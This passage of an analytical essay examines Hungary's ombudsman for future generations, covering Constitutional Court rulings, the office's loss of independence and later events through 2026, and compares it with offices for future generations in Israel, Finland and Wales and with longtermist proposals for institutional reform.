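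The Deputy's role is easiest to establish in Constitutional Court decision 14/2020. In 2017 parliament considered an amendment to the forest law that gave more weight to timber and less to conservation. Bándi told several committees that the bill was unconstitutional, but parliament passed it unchanged. He then asked the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights to petition the Court, and the Commissioner agreed. The Court annulled several provisions and held that the state manages the nation's natural heritage as a trustee for future generations. Without the Deputy's request, the case might never have reached the Court. The case took about three years, during which the disputed rules could apply.

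These decisions are uncertain evidence of the Deputy's influence. Szabó, a former Deputy, was already a constitutional judge when the Court cited his successor in the cases of 2017, 2018 and 2020. A court may also quote an opinion because it supports a conclusion the judges would have reached anyway.

### The Climate Act decision

Decision 5/2025, issued in June 2025, addressed the gap the non-retrogression rule leaves where existing protection is or has become too weak. The Climate Protection Act of 2020 required Hungary to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. Hungary had met that target by 2023, so the Act required no further cuts for the remaining seven years.

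The Court found that this distributed the burden unfairly between present and future generations. It accepted that the clause could not violate non-retrogression, because it set a level of protection for the first time rather than lowering an existing one. But the principles of precaution and prevention require the state to keep reviewing its laws as science and circumstances change, so a law can become unconstitutional even if nobody amends it. The Court annulled the clause with effect from 30 June 2026 and told parliament to pass fuller rules by then on cutting and absorbing emissions, adapting to climate change and becoming more resilient to it. Three judges dissented.

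In *Recent development/climate litigation*, written shortly after the 2026 election, Bándi welcomes the decision as a new, dynamic form of non-retrogression. The Court reasons slightly differently, calling non-retrogression static and deriving the dynamic element from precaution and prevention. On either reasoning, lawyers acting for future generations can now challenge a standard that has fallen behind as well as one that the state has lowered.

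The Deputy did not start this case either. The Court asked for his opinion and those of all ten national park directorates, and says it took them into account. Szabó may have had more influence, though as a judge. HVG's *Elkészült a civil klímatörvény-tervezet, amelyet akár egyből be is nyújthatnának a parlamentnek* (2026) reports that he played a key part in preparing the decision.

Although the Court could annul the clause, it could not make parliament write a better one. The outgoing government proposed nothing, and the deadline passed without a new law. Szabó told HVG in July 2026 that the delay did not worry him because the new government seemed more willing to act and planned to bring in a climate law in the autumn. By then nearly 200 civil groups had presented a 60-page draft of their own, and Bándi, as Deputy, had commented on the plans for it.

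### From the 2022 downgrade to the end of 2026

The Deputy's reliance on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights matters more when the Commissioner's office is reluctant to confront the government. In 2022 the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which assesses the independence and effectiveness of such offices, lowered the Hungarian office from A to B status. The Alliance's main criticism was that the office had not spoken out enough on politically sensitive human rights issues. The same office decides whether the Deputy's requests go any further, although the assessment was not about environmental work.

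Imre Juhász became Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in autumn 2025, after a hearing before parliament's justice committee in September. In the year before the 2026 election, the government moved several emergency decrees on mining, forestry and nature conservation into ordinary law. Bándi thought this permanently put economic interests above environmental ones. He twice asked the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights to challenge such legislation in the Constitutional Court, but wrote after the election that he had not yet succeeded.

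This is the most direct evidence that the merger weakened the office. Fülöp could have filed both petitions himself. The duty to explain refusals does little when a request goes unanswered for months, since the annual report appears only after the year ends.

The opposition party Tisza won the 2026 election by a landslide, and the new government set up a ministry for the living environment. Tisza's majority was also large enough to amend the Fundamental Law, under the same two-thirds rule that Fidesz had used to replace the previous constitution. Fidesz challenged the part of the sixteenth amendment that covers foundations performing public tasks, but the Constitutional Court ruled in August that it had no power to examine the complaint (Ancsy, 2026, *Visszautasította az Alkotmánybíróság a Fidesz egyik alaptörvény-módosítás elleni beadványát*). The government also plans a new constitution,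 so the Deputy's constitutional position is secure only if the new majority wants to keep it.

On 28 October 2026 the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights did petition the Constitutional Court over rules of the kind Bándi had complained about. *Az Alkotmánybírósághoz fordult a tarvágások ügyében az ombudsman* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that the petition challenges wider permission to clear-cut forests meant for nature protection and an exemption for oil and gas extraction from the strict EU safeguards for Natura 2000 sites. Bándi's requests may have prompted the petition, although the announcement did not mention him. The Commissioner filed it only after the government responsible for the rules had lost power.

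Bándi's second term runs until December 2028. There is no known plan to restore an independent office.

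## Other countries' offices and the longtermist case for the model

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it starts with the number of people who may live in the future. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2021 book chapter by John and MacAskill, notes that humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical species. Future people would then probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. Almost everyone whom today's decisions could affect would therefore be someone not yet born, and the argument holds that people's interests matter equally whenever they live.

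Governments spend more than 25 trillion dollars a year and can organise efforts that no private group could manage, so John and MacAskill want to use them to shape the long-term future. But elected politicians usually look only two to five years ahead. John and MacAskill blame ignorance of the future, impatience and self-interest, and the rules of politics. Voters can see how the economy did recently but know little about later conditions, so politicians gain by delivering visible benefits before an election and postponing the burdens until after it.

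An ombudsman is one possible remedy. If nobody in government has to answer for harm to future people, the law can at least make it someone's job to speak for them. But the number of people who could live in the future only shows how much a working remedy would be worth. Whether an ombudsman works is a separate, practical question, and Hungary is one of the few countries that have tried one.

### What the advocates take from Hungary

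The most enthusiastic account is *Guardians of the Future* (Read 2012), by the philosopher and former Green Party councillor Rupert Read. He argues, without relying on numbers, that a people exists over time, so a democracy that counts only the living lets one part of the people rule over the rest. He calls Hungary's office the most striking precedent in the world but considers it far too weak, because it had little power over the laws parliament passed. He quotes János Zlinszky, Fülöp's right-hand man, who described the office as a watchdog rather than a guard dog, since it could raise the alarm but then had to hope that politicians would act.

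Read therefore proposed a council of Guardians, chosen by lot like a jury, who could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of old ones. He may have underrated the Hungarian office on one point, since Fülöp could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. Read thought the office was too weak, but he was writing just as parliament was closing it as an independent body, and most later writers concluded from the closure that it had been too strong.

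Jones, O'Brien and Ryan compared institutions in six countries to find out what might work in Britain (*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, 2024, first published in 2018). They rejected Read's Guardians because bodies with veto powers had not lasted. They recommended starting with an informal all-party group of members of parliament, which they helped to set up in October 2017, and moving later to a formal committee of both Houses. They accepted that this might be nowhere near enough, but preferred a small step to none.

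John (2019) also includes an ombudsman in *Institutions for Future Generations*, a list of 33 possible designs on which he invited comments. His version investigates complaints and can bring legal cases but cannot impose penalties. The entry does not mention Hungary, and John warned that many of the designs might turn out to be unpromising. He credits only one Hungarian, the former Deputy Marcel Szabó, with the idea of a one percent import tax on world trade to pay for projects that benefit future generations.

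By 2021 John and MacAskill had settled on four main proposals: research institutes inside government, permanent citizens' assemblies on the future, compulsory statements of a bill's long-term effects, and eventually a house of parliament devoted to future generations. None of these is an ombudsman. They mention Hungary once, along with Israel, as a sign that institutions with a veto or similarly decisive powers are still "too partisan to survive an election cycle".

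That describes Hungary rather inaccurately. Fülöp had no veto, all five parties had backed his post, and it lasted twenty months after the 2010 election, although that election produced the majority that abolished it.

The proposal closest to the Hungarian model comes from Sweden. *Representation for future generations in Sweden*, a summary by Savén and a colleague, reports the work of a group from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. After interviewing more than 20 politicians, researchers and campaigners, the group recommended an ombudsman who would investigate, give opinions and propose laws but make no binding rulings. Its example was the Swedish Children's Ombudsman, since children can't protect their own interests either. The group rated the idea low on achievability, because Sweden seldom creates ombudsmen, but high on sustainability,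 because they tend to last. Nearly the reverse happened in Hungary, where campaigners got the office on their third attempt but lost it in under four years.

The Swedish summary does not name Hungary, but it repeats the general lesson that institutions with a lot of power early on have not lasted. These writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a single reading of the same two closures. John and MacAskill cite Jones and colleagues for the point, and the Swedish group modelled its project on the British one.

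### Israel, Finland and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from any state body and comment on bills in fields such as health, education, science and the budget, though not on defence or foreign affairs. His most important power was to ask a committee for reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Krajnyák explains that this became an informal veto, because when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date, the commissioner could hold up the bill past the deadline by insisting on giving his opinion first.

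Accounts differ on how hard Shoham pushed. Krajnyák writes that he did not hesitate to defend his strong bargaining position. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, quotes him as saying that he rarely used the power to delay, and then only behind the scenes. Both may be right, since he would seldom have needed to use the power if everyone understood the threat. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it abolished the commission the following year. Members cited the cost and a feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

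Finland's Committee for the Future, founded in 1993, is part of parliament. Its 17 members come from all the parties in proportion to their seats, and Krajnyák notes that they are usually senior figures. The committee studies long-term trends and technology, chooses many of its own subjects and replies to a report on the country's future that the government produces every four years. It cannot investigate complaints or block a bill. Jones and colleagues say that the government has tended to adopt its replies. Their source is an international association of senior parliamentary officials, who are well informed but not fully independent of the parliaments they serve.

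The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh Government and 43 other public bodies to take future generations into account. A commissioner, in place since 2016, advises them, reviews what they do, recommends changes and reports on their progress a year before each Welsh election. Jones and colleagues describe the recommendations as binding, but Smith and Krajnyák describe only powers to advise, review and recommend. The commissioner lacks the special rights in parliament that Shoham and Fülöp had.

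Jones and colleagues thought it was too early to judge what the Welsh office had achieved. But the office was still operating when Krajnyák wrote in 2023, so it has at least lasted longer than the Israeli commission or Hungary's independent office.

| | Main powers | Independence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Demand information, comment on bills, ask for time that could delay them | Commissioner with no recent party role, appointed by the Speaker | 2001–2006 |
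| Hungary's independent Commissioner | Investigate complaints, recommend, go to court | Own staff; removable only by a two-thirds vote | 2008–2011, then a deputy |
| Finland's committee | Study, advise and report | Consists of members of parliament | Since 1993 |
| Wales's commissioner | Advise, review, recommend and report | Separate from government, with its own Act | Since 2016 |

### Whether power explains survival

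Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject institutions that receive too much power too early, and the table seems to support this. They see a dilemma, because an office weak enough for politicians to tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone.

Israel fits this explanation well, because members of the Knesset complained openly about the commission's authority. Shoham also thought that criticism grew as more people listened to him. The evidence for Hungary is more mixed. Smith, drawing on a 2017 interview, writes that some of Fülöp's best-known cases had set him against wealthy supporters of the governing party. Parliament also chose to drop his strongest powers, but the same reform ended the separate posts of three ombudsmen with weaker powers. If Fülöp had only been able to write reports, he would probably still have lost his independence.

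The longtermist literature also overstates his powers. Jones and colleagues credit him with more than 200 legal cases a year, but these were probably complaints, since Fülöp mentioned over 200 substantive complaints a year in the 2017 interview. They also say he could enforce rulings, although he needed a court to stop a polluter. According to Smith, he never used his power to have official decisions suspended. His staff was too small to use it consistently, and he thought that using it would make him part of the government instead of an overseer.

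Governments abolish weak institutions too. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise and report, and it had no law of its own protecting it. The government closed it in 2010, and Jones and colleagues think its criticism of ministers was a likely reason. Welsh politicians concluded that such a body needs its own Act, although having one did not save the offices in Israel or Hungary. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about 60 billion dollars, but Congress abolished it anyway. John and MacAskill use this office to support their proposal for research institutes, but its abolition is hard to reconcile with their expectation that moderate reforms will be safer from repeal.

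A lack of defenders may threaten an office's survival as much as having too much power. Smith quotes the policy scholar Jonathan Boston, who observed that an office for future generations has few supporters because the people it serves do not yet exist and few lobby groups regard a general long-term body as vital to them. Anyone who profits from present policy also has a reason to oppose it. Finland's committee largely avoids this problem because every party has members on it who would lose something if it closed. Separate offices can also last, as New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment has since 1986. That office mainly investigates and advises, so its survival is compatible with either explanation.

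Strong powers probably add to the danger, as the Israeli case suggests, but four institutions are too few to separate the effect of those powers from that of party support, cost or a change of constitution. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success, although Jones and colleagues include it among their three main indicators. A short-lived office can do lasting good if it prevents irreversible damage, while a committee may last for decades and change very little. Even Finland's 33 years are short compared with the periods longtermists have in mind.

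### Objections to the model

Voters do not choose an ombudsman and cannot vote him out, which raises the question of why he should obstruct the people they did choose. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, answer that an ombudsman cannot punish or compel anyone. They think this makes the office easier to reconcile with democracy and more acceptable to governments, and they point to ombudsmen in other fields who have made a political difference without such powers. Their argument applies better to Hungary's present Deputy than to Fülöp, who could sue polluters.

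Smith has a reply that also applies to stronger offices. Following the French theorist Pierre Rosanvallon, he argues that parliament may create an independent body to correct a known weakness in its own work, and that the body's legitimacy comes from the law that created it. Parliament can always take the powers back. Smith acknowledges the drawback that a government can abolish the office as soon as it becomes annoying and face few consequences.

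The objection that nobody can check what future people want is harder to answer. They cannot appoint, correct or dismiss their representative. Religious politicians in Israel suspected Shoham of promoting a secular future in the name of the unborn. He replied that he was trying to leave later generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith finds this too abstract, because people disagree about which choices are worth keeping open and who should pay for them. Future people will also have conflicting interests, as the living do, so a policy could help most of them and still ruin the lives of some.

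There is also a philosophical puzzle, the non-identity problem. Large decisions affect which people are born as well as how well they live, so it is hard to say that a decision harmed someone who would not have existed without it. Smith thinks this matters little in practical politics, where people usually dispute whether a particular official is the right person to judge.

His own remedy is to involve the public. Randomly chosen citizens could hear evidence, discuss it and advise the office, which would give it a wider range of views and perhaps more defenders. The Welsh commissioner has gone partway towards this, consulting 1,300 people on the office's plan for 2017 to 2023. Fülöp relied on complaints, and said in the 2017 interview that he had not wanted to impose his own vision. Smith points out that complaint systems tend to attract confident, politically active people. Since all these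 people are alive now, they can broaden an ombudsman's judgement but can't confirm that it is what future people would want.

An office might also come to serve the interests it was meant to restrain. Lobbies have money and staff, and politicians may prefer a commissioner who causes no trouble. For their own proposals, John and MacAskill suggest safeguards such as having professional associations choose researchers, and selecting assembly members by lot for well-paid terms of about two years. These safeguards work best for bodies with many members, but an ombudsman is one person. In Hungary, a party with two thirds of the seats can elect him without any other party's votes.

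Local residents can capture an office, just as companies can. Fülöp's objections to the Szerencs power plant, for example, also suited residents who did not want the plant's lorries. An office that depends on complaints has to work out each time whether the complainants' interests coincide with those of future generations.

For longtermists, the most serious doubt about the model is whether it addresses the dangers that worry them most. Jones and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that could kill a tenth of humanity or more, such as nuclear war and pandemics. An ombudsman usually responds to something an authority has already done, and nobody can bring a case about a pandemic until it has begun. Fülöp could open investigations himself but seldom did, and he gave more weight to the near future. John and MacAskill, by contrast, want governments to assess effects centuries away without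 discounting them merely because they are distant.

To address this, Jones and colleagues recommend that the mandate of any institution for future generations include an explicit duty to consider existential risks from new technology, meaning risks that could end civilisation or the human species, as well as environmental harm. The technologies they list include artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and geoengineering. They argue that scientists understand these risks less well than older ones, and that a country that reduces them bears the burden while the benefit goes to the whole world, and largely to people not yet born. Of the six institutions they studied, only Israel's had a mandate that covered technological risks.

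A broader mandate might not be enough by itself, since Hungary's Deputy has one and still works almost entirely on the environment.
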